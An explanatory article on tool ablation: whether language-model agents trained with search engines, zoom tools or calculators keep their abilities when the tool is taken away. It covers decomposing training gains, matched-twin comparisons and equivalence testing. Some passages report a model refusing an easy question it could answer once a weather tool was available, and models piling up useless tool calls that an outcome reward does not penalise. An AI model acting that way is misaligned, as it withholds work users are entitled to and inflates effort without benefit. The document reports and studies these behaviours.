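# Do agents trained with search tools still search when the tool is taken away?

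## What a search tool does, and what can remain without it

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using numerical weights set by training. Developers often connect a model to outside programs, called tools, which the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. A search tool is a common example. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, with the result of each tool call feeding into the next step. When developers train an agent with a search tool and then test it without one, its score sometimes falls a long way and sometimes hardly changes. If the score hardly changes, the model may have learned to carry out a search of its own, but there are also more ordinary explanations.

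### Two meanings of search

Researchers use the word "search" for two different activities. One is retrieval, which means fetching information from a store, as a web search engine does. The other is lookahead, which means generating possible future actions and comparing where they lead before choosing one. A chess engine does this when it tries out a move, the opponent's replies and its own answers to those, scores the resulting positions and chooses the move with the best prospects.

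Without a search tool, an agent that has never seen a timetable can't work out a departure time by reasoning longer, but it can still work out routes from what it learned about the town in training.

### One training episode with a search engine

Search-R1 is a method for training a language model to use a search engine. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the reference recipe for such agents. Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make text that led to high scores more likely. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba, mainly in versions with 3 and 7 billion weights.

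The model starts each episode with a question and a short instruction to reason between one pair of tags, write a query between a second pair whenever it lacks some knowledge, and put its final answer between a third. When the model closes a query tag, the surrounding software halts it, sends the query to a retriever that searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and pastes the top three passages into the text. The model then continues writing, and the cycle repeats until it writes an answer or reaches its limit of four actions.

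Jin and colleagues give an example from a trained model. The question asks for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume "Curious" was born. The model first searched for the perfume and got a passage naming Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and got "McComb, Mississippi". Although it now had the answer, it ran a third search, for the location of McComb, before answering correctly. A second model, trained on the same questions without a search engine, guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston.

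Each episode is scored with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The reward is 1 if that answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification, though the model, having just written "McComb, Mississippi", stated that it needed to find out which city and state that was. Either way, the reward does not distinguish the two useful queries from the unnecessary third one.

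The training algorithm computes a loss for each token, which determines how the weights change. The retrieved passages are in the same stream of text as the model's own words, but the model did not write them, so Jin and colleagues exclude them from the loss. They give every token a marker I, equal to 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from a passage. If u is the update term for a token, the training objective is the sum of I × u divided by the sum of I, which is the average of u over the tokens the model wrote. Without this mask, Jayadas and colleagues write, training would push the model to predict "corpus text it never chose". The 7-billion-weight model averaged 0.431 exact-match accuracy over seven question-answering datasets with the mask and 0.343 without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, gives the same rule for tool results in general.

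The mask also affects what a model can keep once the search engine is gone, because the model is never directly trained to store the passages in its weights. It may still learn some of their content, since when it writes that Spears comes from McComb, those are its own tokens, and a correct final answer reinforces them. But it wrote them with the passage in view, so training mostly rewards using a passage that is present. *R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate step intended to make the model remember what it retrieved. A second model rewrites successful episodes as reasoning without search calls, and an additional loss term trains the agent to reproduce the rewritten text.

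### Taking the tool away

A tool ablation tests a model with a tool removed or disabled to see what changes. The model's tool-available accuracy is the share of tasks it solves with the tool, and its tool-free accuracy is the share it solves without it. The tool gap is tool-available accuracy minus tool-free accuracy.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, provide an example. They took the published Search-R1 model, which searched on every question they gave it, and asked it for a second answer under a prompt that allowed only its own knowledge. Its average accuracy was 39.4% with search and 27.6% without, a tool gap of 11.8 points. (They report the same 27.6% for a different model that trained with no search at all. That may be coincidence or may come from shared labels, so I would not lean on the decimal.)

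An "unchanged score" can mean either that the tool gap is close to zero or that the model's tool-free accuracy is the same after training as before. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports the second kind of result. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, tool training moved tool-free accuracy from 91.6% to 91.4% in one comparison and from 85.3% to 85.6% in another. This shows that the training did no damage, but not that the model absorbed anything from the tool.

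Misjudging how much an agent depends on its search tool has practical consequences. An evaluator who tests an agent offline may underrate what it can do with a search engine. An operator who cuts off a tool to remove an ability may not succeed if the model no longer depends on the tool. A developer may attribute good scores with a tool to skilful searching when the model has just become better at answering questions.

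Few studies compare a search-trained model whose search engine has been removed with a matched model trained without one. Part of the argument, including some of what follows, therefore relies on experiments with calculators and image tools.

### Five explanations of an unchanged score

A model may still answer correctly without its tool because it never needed the tool. It can call a tool constantly and gain nothing from it, because an outcome reward is given for a correct answer whether or not the call contributed. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) describes this with a tool that zooms in on part of an image. On V\*, a test of fine visual detail, the model's tool-free accuracy was already 71.9% at the start of training, so most of the questions did not require zooming. That accuracy rose to 83.3% over training, while the model went on calling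 the tool frequently.

With a search engine, the more likely shortcut is parametric knowledge, the facts stored in the model's weights. Language models train on large amounts of text before they are given a tool, and that text covers the subjects of popular quiz questions well. A closed-book test, in which the model answers without looking anything up, gives some idea of how much it already knows. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, with no search and no further training, correctly answered 40.8% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, but only 3.1% of those in MuSiQue, which require chaining several facts together. Removing search could therefore lower an agent's trivia score only slightly, for reasons unrelated to its training with the tool.

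General improvement can also hide the effect of removing a tool. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 questions without its tool and 60 with it. After training, it solves 61 without the tool and 71 with it. The tool still helps the model solve ten more questions, but comparing the new 61 with the old 60 would make it seem unnecessary.

Gains of this kind occur even when training includes no tool. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models to answer factual questions with no search engine and no written reasoning, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, rose from 21.4% to 34.1% for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5. The team had removed test questions about the same facts as the training questions, so the model was not repeating answers it had learned in training. Training mostly made the model reliable at giving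 answers it had previously produced only occasionally, since the original model could usually reach the same facts when given 256 attempts per question.

After search training, the model in *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which reads both images and text, answered more questions correctly without searching. The paper attributes this to better use of internal knowledge. That may well be right, but the search tool may not have caused it. For image tools, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* that most of the improvement during training also appeared with the tool switched off.

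Another possibility is that the model learned to do the tool's computation itself. Internalisation is an improvement in what the model can do without the tool, caused by training with the tool. It is hard to establish because the cause has to be shown. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) shows that such a finding may not hold across model families. When tested without a zoom tool, Qwen2.5-VL models that had trained with the tool beat one that had not, and the paper suggests that what they learned from longer practice with image regions was stored in their weights. With InternVL and Gemma, every tool-trained model did worse than its counterpart trained without the tool.

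Finally, the test may have been too small to show a drop. Song and colleagues used 500 questions from each of three datasets, which is a common size. Suppose that removing a tool on a 500-question test turns 40 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. The measured loss is 2 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 5. The difference is not statistically significant, but that is a poor reason to believe that nothing was lost. With 10,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from a loss of about 1.3 points to a loss of about 2.7, which excludes zero.

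These explanations can be true at the same time. A model might already know a third of the answers, improve generally during training, and still lose something that a small test does not detect.

### What a model could take over, and what it could not

Whether a model can internalise a tool's work depends on what the tool contributes. In a computation-bound task, the tool only processes what the model already has. A calculator can multiply 4,817 by 236 to get 1,136,812, but so can a model that has learned long multiplication. In an information-bound task, the tool supplies information the model lacks. A search engine can find yesterday's football result, which is in neither the question nor the model's weights.

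Training with a search engine cannot close that second gap, because a model's weights change only during training, in response to the text and rewards that training provides. Practice may teach the model to write sharper queries, read passages more carefully, or guess scores more sensibly from what it knows of the two teams. But the weights contain no record of a match played after training ended. The same is true of an older fact that never came up in training, or that came up only in masked passages and didn't affect what the model itself wrote.

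The terms come from *Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which studies image tools. Which term applies depends on the task and the input, so the same tool can provide computation in one case and information in another. If small print in a photograph survives when the software shrinks the picture for the model, zooming in is computation. If the shrinking has destroyed the print, zooming in on the original supplies information. In the paper's experiments, models absorbed part of the tool's benefit in the first case and almost none in the second.

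It is harder to tell which facts a model has in its weights, since failing to state a fact doesn't prove that the weights lack it. Yang and colleagues looked at questions that the original model never answered correctly in 128 attempts. After training without any tool, it answered between 6% and 13% of them correctly. They suggest that some of those facts were already in the weights but were too deeply suppressed for the model to state them.

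Retrieval thus often supplies information the model lacks, while lookahead often supplies computation. In chess, the position and the rules determine, in principle, everything an engine could report. A model that knows the rules could therefore do some of the engine's work, though perhaps far less of it in the time available. Lookahead also supplies information when the tool runs on a simulator containing facts the model has never seen, such as the layout of a hidden maze.

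Models may continue to search internally after losing a search tool, but this is a hypothesis to test, and "internal search" has no settled definition in this literature. A workable definition is a process, inside the model or in the text it writes, that generates candidates, compares them and uses the comparison to choose. For example, a model searches in this sense if it writes out three chess moves, follows each for a few turns and plays the one that ends best. A model could also play the same move without searching, because the position resembles thousands in its training data, so a good score alone cannot establish internal search.

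Recalling a fact does not meet the definition either, even if it looks like retrieval. *RING* (2026) is a borderline case. It trains a model to "search" its own weights by writing out the title and content of a stored item before it answers, and rewards the model for how closely each matches the correct item. This is internal search if the model weighs several stored items against one another and picks one, but it is recall if the model goes straight to a single item and writes it out.

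## Testing the same model with and without its tool

A tool ablation is most informative when the same model answers every question twice, once with the tool and once without. Comparing the questions where the model used the tool with those where it didn't can be misleading, because the model chooses when to use it. For example, if a model zooms in only on difficult pictures, it will do worse on those questions than on the others, even if every zoom helped.

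In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with and without its tools on 6,431 questions about photographs, charts and illustrated maths problems. One tool enlarged part of an image and the other ran Python code. The model had first learned to imitate worked examples, most of which contained a single tool call, and then went through reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. It scored 67.67% with the tools and 67.66% without them, a difference of one question, even though it called them on 75% of the questions when they were available.

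If a model scores about the same with and without its tools, the tools may have changed nothing, or they may have corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. Readers can't tell which from the total scores alone. The size of the gap between the scores also depends on how the experimenter removed the tools.

### Three ways to remove a tool

The cleanest method is to delete the tool from the prompt. Prompts normally describe each tool in a schema, which gives its name, purpose and call format. For their tool-free runs, Hu and colleagues deleted the schemas and the advice on using the tools, and left a two-sentence instruction to reason carefully and solve the problem from the image and question. This measures what the model can do when nothing in its input suggests a tool.

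An experimenter can also leave the schema in place and refuse the calls. This tests how the model performs with a broken tool, which may be much harder than having no tool. Ma and colleagues, who studied an image-zooming tool, tried both methods on two models before training them. Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.4% with the schema deleted and 42.6% with the schema shown but calls forbidden. The newer Qwen3-VL dropped further, from 53.0% to 40.0%. With a working tool, Qwen3-VL scored 61.2%, so its tool gap was 8.2 points by the first method and 21.2 by the second. Most of the larger gap exists because forbidding calls lowered the model's score, so Ma and colleagues use the deleted schema as their baseline.

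The choice of baseline can determine whether a tool appears to help or hurt. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, without further training, on school-level arithmetic problems padded with distracting sentences. The model scored 85.4% with ordinary written reasoning and 84.8% when the prompt imposed a tool-calling style but offered no tool. It scored 30.6% when it could call a calculator that always returned an empty placeholder, and 52.1% with a real calculator. The real calculator raised the score by 21.5 points compared with the placeholder, but lowered it by about 33 points compared with either condition without a tool.

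Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the model could already solve the problems where the calculator seemed to help. The model solved 673 problems with the real calculator that it had missed with the empty one, but it had solved 603 of those by ordinary reasoning. Using refused calls as the baseline would attribute all 673 solutions to the calculator.

They found a milder version of the same reversal with retrieval. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different passages, Qwen3-4B scored 74.8% without tools, 56.7% with search and sentence-reading tools that returned nothing, and 72.3% when those tools worked. The larger Qwen3-32B's three scores were within about two points of one another, so the drop in score from a broken tool varies a good deal between models.

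Some experiments block tool calls partway through a task. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on long reasoning problems, the experimenters let a model solve a step by writing and running a program. They then told the model it could run no more code, but left the working program and its output in view. The smaller of two models scored 0.2% and then 0% as it revised its answers, and the larger stayed at 0.4%. Seeing a correct program evidently helped little when the models couldn't run it. The experiment doesn't show how the same models would do on a fresh prompt that never mentioned code.

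The remaining option is to treat the model's tool calls as plain text, so that no program intercepts them and the model carries on writing. It may ignore the missing result, or it may make one up and reason from it. Cui and colleagues deliberately train a model to write its own version of an image tool's output. A good score under this method could mean that the model can supply what the tool would have returned, or that it never needed the result.

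A residual tool call is a request that the model still writes when no tool will answer it. Deleting the schema does not always prevent these calls, because training may have made them habitual. Whoever runs the test has to decide how to handle them. If the software stops at the call and marks the unfinished answer wrong, the tool gap will include questions that the model could have answered if allowed to continue.

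### Splitting the gain from training

A single paired test measures the tool gap at one moment. Ma and colleagues repeated the test throughout training to find out how much of a model's improvement had to do with the tool. They call their method MED, for measure, explain and diagnose.

Let F(t) be tool-free accuracy and W(t) tool-available accuracy at checkpoint t, where a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training and t = 0 is the model before training. The tool gap is

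G(t) = W(t) − F(t).

Tool-available accuracy is then always F(t) + G(t), so the total gain from training splits into two parts:

W(t) − W(0) = [F(t) − F(0)] + [G(t) − G(0)].

The first bracket is the tool-free drift, the change that also appears with the tool switched off. The second is the tool-induced drift, the change in the gap between results with and without the tool.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model takes a test of 100 questions. Before training, it gets 40 right without its tool and 45 with it. After training, it gets 58 right without the tool and 66 with it. The score with the tool has risen by 21 questions. Tool-free drift, the improvement in the score without the tool, accounts for 18 of them. The other 3 come from the gap between the two scores, which has widened from 5 to 8.

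The split is pure arithmetic and holds for any four numbers, so it cannot say whether the 18 questions reflect internalisation or general improvement.

Comparing only the start and end of training can miss changes in between, such as a gap that widens and then narrows. Ma and colleagues therefore also plot the absolute size of each drift throughout training and measure the area under each curve. The tool contribution ratio is the tool-induced area divided by the sum of both areas. If both drifts in the invented example grew steadily, the ratio would be 3/21, or about 0.14. The ratio ranges from 0, when all the movement was in tool-free accuracy, to 1, when all of it was in the gap. The name is a little misleading, because a shrinking gap raises the ratio as much as a growing one.

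### What the zoom tool added

Ma and colleagues trained two vision-language models, which read images as well as text, with a crop-and-zoom tool. The model gives the corners of a rectangle, and the tool returns an enlarged view of that region. Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion weights, had no earlier training with this tool, while Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, did. Each model trained on about 15,000 questions with an outcome reward and no bonus for calling the tool. The team tested both on six benchmarks of fine visual detail at 21 checkpoints, including the starting model.

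The averages over the six benchmarks, in per cent, were as follows (the gaps are in percentage points).

| | Qwen2.5-VL, before | Qwen2.5-VL, after | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy | 48.36 | 63.36 | 52.99 | 69.31 |
| Tool-available accuracy | 41.93 | 65.35 | 61.24 | 74.23 |
| Tool gap | −6.43 | +1.99 | +8.25 | +4.92 |

Qwen2.5-VL gained 23.4 points in total, of which 15.0 were tool-free drift and 8.4 were tool-induced drift. Most of the tool-induced drift made up for a deficit the model had before training, when it scored 6.4 points lower with the tool than without it. After training, it scored only 2 points higher with the tool than without it.

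Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose by 13.0 points with the tool and 16.3 points without it, narrowing the gap between the two by 3.3 points. This is consistent with internalisation, but general improvement could also narrow the gap if it extends to questions that once needed the tool.

The tool contribution ratio was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues conclude that over 70% of what the models learned was improvement that didn't depend on the tool. The ratios are fairly rough. A second calculation gave almost the same values, with 95% intervals of 0.20 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.10 to 0.31 for Qwen3-VL. The ratios also come from one tool and two related models, so I would not apply the 70% figure to search engines, where tasks more often depend on information the model lacks.

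Cui and colleagues used the same measure and found that the gap rose and then fell over one training schedule. Averaged over four runs, it reached 6.4 points at step 125 and later shrank to 3.6. They infer that tool-free accuracy was catching up, because the model's task score was still rising while the gap shrank. But that score eventually fell from its peak, and a falling score with the tool also narrows the gap. The gap is therefore much more informative when reported with both accuracies.

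A wide gap is ambiguous too. The tool may add a lot, or the model may have stopped doing work it could do itself. Bohacek and Zhang warn in *Improving Tool Internalization for Small Models* that training with a tool and an outcome reward is prone to the second problem, which they call cognitive offloading.

### Four ways a tool changes an answer

A gap of a few points can hide a lot of movement in both directions. To bring this out, Ma and colleagues sort the questions by whether the model answers correctly without the tool, and then look at what happens to each when the tool is available. Four kinds of change contribute to the gap:

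- Call gain: the model is wrong without the tool, and right after calling it.
- Schema gain: the model is wrong without the tool, and right when the tool is available, although it does not call it.
- Call harm: the model is right without the tool, and wrong after calling it.
- Schema harm: the model is right without the tool, and wrong when the tool is available, although it does not call it.

The tool gap equals the two gains minus the two harms, each as a share of all questions. In the invented example, the trained model's gap of 8 might be 12 + 2 − 4 − 2, in which case access to the tool changed the outcome on 20 questions.

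Access to a tool can make a model's answers worse even when the model doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy factual questions, first with no tool and then with a related tool that could not help. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool on only 7.8% of the questions. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but when it had a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were almost unaffected.

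Bad calls can do just as much harm. Hu and colleagues trained another copy of their model to imitate examples with four or more tool calls each. After this stage, and before reinforcement learning, it scored 63.5% without tools and 43.5% with them. The model did better without tools because it had learned to use them badly, so the gap alone is not evidence of an impressive inner ability.

Each of the four terms is a product of three factors, which Ma and colleagues call mass, policy and quality. For call gain, mass is the share of questions the model gets wrong without the tool, policy is the share of those questions on which it calls the tool, and quality is the share of those calls that lead to a right answer. Suppose the trained model in the invented example calls its tool on 30 of the 42 questions it would otherwise get wrong, and gets 12 of those 30 right. The call gain is then 0.42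 × 30/42 × 12/30 = 0.12, or 12 questions in 100.

Suppose further practice halves the 42 failures to 21, while the model calls the tool as often and as well as before. The call gain falls to 6 because the tool has fewer mistakes left to correct. A shrinking call gain is therefore weak evidence about how well the model uses the tool, and equally weak evidence that the model has learned to do the tool's work itself.

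Training in the zoom experiment appears to have brought a fairly modest gain, mainly by making tool calls less harmful. The chance that a call would spoil an answer that the model could get right on its own fell from 39.8% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 15.7% to 6.8% for Qwen3-VL. The chance that a call would correct an answer that the model would get wrong on its own changed little, from 9.7% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 41.1% to 36.6% for Qwen3-VL, with overlapping 95% intervals for both models. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to "safely coexist" with the tool rather than master it.

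The questions a model still fails late in training may be harder than those it failed at the start, so a constant rescue rate could reflect real progress. To check this, Ma and colleagues followed the fixed set of questions that each model had failed before training. The rescue rate on that set rose substantially, but it improved little on the questions that the model still could not answer without the tool at the later checkpoint. The added skill therefore helped mainly on questions that the model was also learning to answer unaided.

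Two of the researchers then inspected persistent failures by hand. On three of the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL got 370 questions wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and also got them wrong with the tool. It never called the tool on 271 of these. In a sample of 100 from that group, the researchers judged that it should have called the tool on 82. On the 99 questions where it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong region in 52 and cropped the right region but still answered wrongly in another 37. The tool gap measures only the benefit this model got from the tool, so it can be small even when the tool could have helped more.

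Hu and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why a model might keep calling a tool that adds nothing. They describe an idealised case of training on a single question, where I is the probability that an attempt uses a tool, C is the accuracy of attempts that do, and D is the accuracy of attempts that don't. An outcome reward changes I at the rate I × (1 − I) × (C − D), so tool calls become more common when C is higher than D and less common when it is lower. When C and D are equal, training doesn't change I, and the model can keep calling a useless tool indefinitely.

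### When two scores count as comparable

When the tool gap is close to zero, an experimenter can claim that the model performs comparably without its tool only if the interval for the difference lies entirely inside a margin, the largest difference that would still count as unimportant. The lack of a significant difference is not enough. The experimenter has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is always possible to find one wide enough to support the claim.

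Suppose that a model answers 500 questions with and without its tool. Without the tool it loses 25 answers that it had right and gains 15 that it had wrong. The net loss is 10 questions, or 2 points. Let b be the number lost, c the number gained and n the number of questions. The standard error of the loss, which measures how far it would typically vary from one sample of questions to another, is

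√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The standard error here is about 1.26 points. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 0 to 4 points. This supports the claim that the two scores are equivalent to within 5 points, but not to within 3. Showing equivalence to within 3 points would take about 2,200 questions if the proportions stayed the same.

The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One tests whether any loss is smaller than the margin, and the other tests whether any gain is smaller than the margin.

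McNemar's test, which researchers often use for paired results, instead checks for evidence of any difference at all. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the statistic as (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). Only the answers that changed enter the formula, because a question with the same outcome both times provides no information about a difference. In the invented case the statistic is 81/40, or about 2.0, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The same 500 questions therefore show no significant loss and establish equivalence to within 5 points but not to within 3. These findings are consistent with one another. When few answers change, the approximation behind the formula is poor, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, switches to an exact version of the test below 25 changed answers.

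Ignoring the pairing makes the estimate much less precise. For example, the model might score 60% with the tool and 58% without it. If an analyst treated the two runs as separate samples of 500 questions each, the 90% interval for the change in score when the tool is removed would run from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 7, so the result would fail even the 5-point margin.

*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutors, shows how the choice of margin can change the conclusion. Two of its conditions differed by 2.1 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 6.2, so they were equivalent to within 10 points but not to within 5. The study used an equivalence test for independent samples, but each condition covered 106 tutoring scenarios with five models, so a paired analysis might have given a narrower interval.

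By this standard, the zoom experiment does not settle the final gap between Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy with and without the tool. Ma and colleagues give 95% intervals of 60.6% to 65.9% without the tool and 62.8% to 68.0% with it. The overlap does not establish that the two accuracies are equivalent. Establishing that would require an interval for the gap itself, which depends on how many individual answers changed between the two conditions.

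The pooled result from Hu and colleagues is much firmer. They set no margin in advance, but their test was large. Both runs scored 67.7%, and even if they had disagreed on as many questions as those scores allow, a 90% interval for the gap would extend only about 1.7 points either side of zero.

That pooled figure combines five benchmarks with differing results. With the tools, the model got 48 more questions right on CharXiv, a chart-reading test, and 24 more on WeMath, a maths test. It got 36 fewer right on ChartQA, also a chart-reading test, 34 fewer on MathVista, which sets maths problems with pictures, and 1 fewer on V\*. Overall, it got one more question right with the tools. Some of these differences may be chance, but similar totals across the five benchmarks don't show that the model does equally well with and without tools on any one kind of question. Someone who wanted this model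 to read charts like those in CharXiv, where it scored 40.8% with tools and 36.0% without, would have reason to keep the tools.

Some answers also change for reasons unrelated to the tool. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports two runs of the same test, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 judged one set of 18 flawed problems. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. In a tool ablation, such random changes would count as gains and harms. They tend to cancel out in the difference between the scores with and without the tool, but they inflate the separate counts of gains and harms.

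Ma and colleagues limited the problem by having the model always pick its most likely next token, which removes deliberate randomness. Adding or deleting a schema can still change the model's choice when the top tokens are almost equally likely. Running the tool-free test twice would show how many answers change without the tool's involvement and provide a baseline for interpreting the four terms.

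### What tool-free accuracy stands for

Ma and colleagues use tool-free accuracy to measure a model's intrinsic capability. They describe this as a practical choice and do not claim that it perfectly isolates what the model can do independently of its experience with the tool. Every training prompt included the tool's schema, so the model did not practise on tool-free prompts like those in the test, and a low score might partly reflect that unfamiliarity. To show that the tool caused a rise in the score, researchers would need to compare the model with a matched one trained without the tool.

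## Models trained with the tool against models trained without it

A twin is a second model that starts from the same weights and is trained the same way on the same questions, but never has the tool. Researchers test both models without the tool and compare their scores.

The invented model answered 40 of 100 questions without its tool before training and 58 afterwards. If its twin, trained without the tool, also reaches 58, practice accounts for the whole improvement. If the twin reaches only 50, training with the tool added 8 correct answers, and this gain is the internalisation. If the twin reaches 65, training with the tool led to 7 fewer correct answers than training without it would have. The tool-free drift is 18 questions in all three cases.

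The two models' training should differ only in whether they had the tool. Developers often teach a model to call a tool by having it imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning begins, and this imitation can change the model's other skills. If the model trained without the tool skips that stage, the comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the examples. Training also involves random sampling, so two runs with identical settings produce different models, and a small difference between one model trained with the tool and one trained without it may be due to chance.

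Even a comparison with a well-matched twin shows only that the tool caused a gain, not how. Many of the training algorithms in these studies score several attempts at each question relative to one another. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that question. If the tool lets one attempt in eight succeed, the model can learn from a question that its twin always fails. It may then do better than its twin when neither has the tool because it has learned from harder questions, not because it can do the tool's computation itself.

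### The Countdown experiment

The Stanford student project that warned of cognitive offloading compares a model trained with a tool to a matched model trained without it, though the tool is a calculator rather than a search engine. The two students trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion weights, to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing three or four given numbers, using each once. For example, given 44, 19 and 35, the player can reach 98 with 44 + 19 + 35. The task is computation-bound because the question contains everything needed to solve it.

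The calculator worked much like the search engine in Search-R1, except that the model wrote an expression between the tags and got back its value. A correct solution earned a reward of 1, a wrong one in the right format earned 0.1, and anything else earned nothing.

At first the small model almost never called the calculator, so the students had it imitate 4,900 correct solutions, each with at least one calculator call, from a 7-billion-parameter model. They then trained three copies of the resulting model for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One copy always had the calculator, and another never did. For the third, the chance that the calculator would work in a given attempt fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first two-thirds of training and stayed at 0 for the last third.

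The students then gave each copy 16 attempts at each of 50 new puzzles. Pass@1 is the share of attempts that succeed, and pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

| Calculator during training | pass@1 without it | pass@8 without it | pass@1 with it | pass@8 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (the twin) | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.484 | 0.615 |
| Always | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.543 | 0.721 |
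| Gradually withdrawn | 0.368 | 0.650 | 0.488 | 0.643 |

The copy trained with the calculator throughout did best when it could still use it. But that training left its unaided pass@1 about 33 points lower than that of the copy trained without a calculator, or only a tenth as high.

The 95% intervals are 0.036 ± 0.02 and, for the twin, 0.368 ± 0.09, so luck in the choice of puzzles cannot explain the gap. But the intervals cover only the choice of puzzles. The students trained each copy once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 0.036 would vary between training runs.

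Gradual withdrawal prevented the damage. The students also conclude that the third copy internalised arithmetic, because its average reward kept rising after the calculator was permanently removed, from 0.420 to 0.485. But the copy was then practising without a calculator, as the twin had from the start, and practice alone could have produced the rise. The third copy and the twin both finished at 0.368 on a single attempt, so by that measure internalisation was zero. The third copy was slightly ahead on pass@8, but the intervals overlap heavily, and the students call that result suggestive. A test of 50 puzzles could easily miss a real gain of five points.

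The project also shows why the model trained without the tool needs the same starting point as the model trained with it. Another copy skipped the imitation stage, trained without a calculator, and scored a pass@1 of 0.553. The students think imitating the larger model made the small one forget some of what it knew about Countdown. Anyone who compared the calculator-trained copy with this one would have blamed the calculator for that loss too.

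### Habit or lost skill

The students think the model scored only 0.036 because it kept trying to call the missing calculator, not because it had lost the ability to solve the puzzles. About two-thirds of its 800 attempts without the calculator contained at least one tool call, while neither the twin nor the third copy made any. In one attempt, the model had to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. It wrote a calculator request for 73 − 49 − 41, then repeatedly requested the value of "17" until it ran out of room, without ever giving an answer.

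Habit clearly explains a good part of the collapse, but probably not all of it. About 34% of the attempts contained no calculator call. Even if every correct answer came from those attempts, their success rate would be about 0.11 (0.036/0.34), or about 0.16 at the top of the 95% interval, compared with the twin's 0.368. So the model also did badly when it didn't call the calculator. It may have skipped the calls mainly on puzzles it would have failed anyway, in which case this comparison exaggerates the loss of skill.

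The students' examples don't help their case. They write that the first request in the failed attempt found the correct value, 17, but 73 − 49 − 41 is −17. The right solution is 49 + 41 − 73. They also present the third copy's unaided solution to a puzzle as an example of internalised arithmetic, but that solution gives 44 × 19 as 876 instead of 836 before reaching the correct sum.

The score of 0.543 with the calculator shows that the model could still choose promising combinations of numbers to try. The calculator worked out their values, so the score doesn't show that the model could do this itself. A more direct test would prevent the model from writing the calculator tags, so it had to continue in ordinary text. If pass@1 then rose close to 0.368, the students would be right about the cause.

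A second set of runs suggests that the collapse depends on how strong the model's habit of calling the calculator is before reinforcement learning. Here the model first imitated 865 of its own solutions, which taught it the format of a calculator call but not the habit of making one. Training with the calculator then did no harm, as pass@1 without it was 0.579, against 0.551 for the matching model trained without the tool. But the model made fewer than 0.22 calls per attempt even when it had the calculator, so it had hardly trained with the tool.

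### Why the habit can grow

An outcome reward can strengthen a model's existing habit of calling a tool. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to solve competition maths problems with a Python interpreter. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model's average number of turns with a tool call rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. They point out that an outcome reward doesn't penalise tool calls, so a call is worth making if it raises the chance of a correct answer at all.

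Further training with a penalty of 0.05 for each tool call in a correct solution reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's calls from 5.1 per problem to 1.7 across three maths tests, while its average accuracy fell by only about one point. Most of the original calls were therefore contributing very little to accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues did not train a comparison model without Python, but they did test their models without tools. They counted a problem as solved if the model got it right in at least half of its attempts. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 9 before training and 1 afterwards. On the easier problems of GSM8K, its score fell from 1,234 to 1,195 out of 1,319. The 32-billion-parameter model's scores barely changed, falling from 11 to 10 on the AIME and from 1,274 to 1,270 on GSM8K.

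These figures fit the idea that small models lose more by relying on a tool. But the training included both imitation and reinforcement learning, and either could have caused the loss. The same model trained without the tool would probably have improved, so comparing the tool-trained model with its untrained version may understate the harm from training with the tool.

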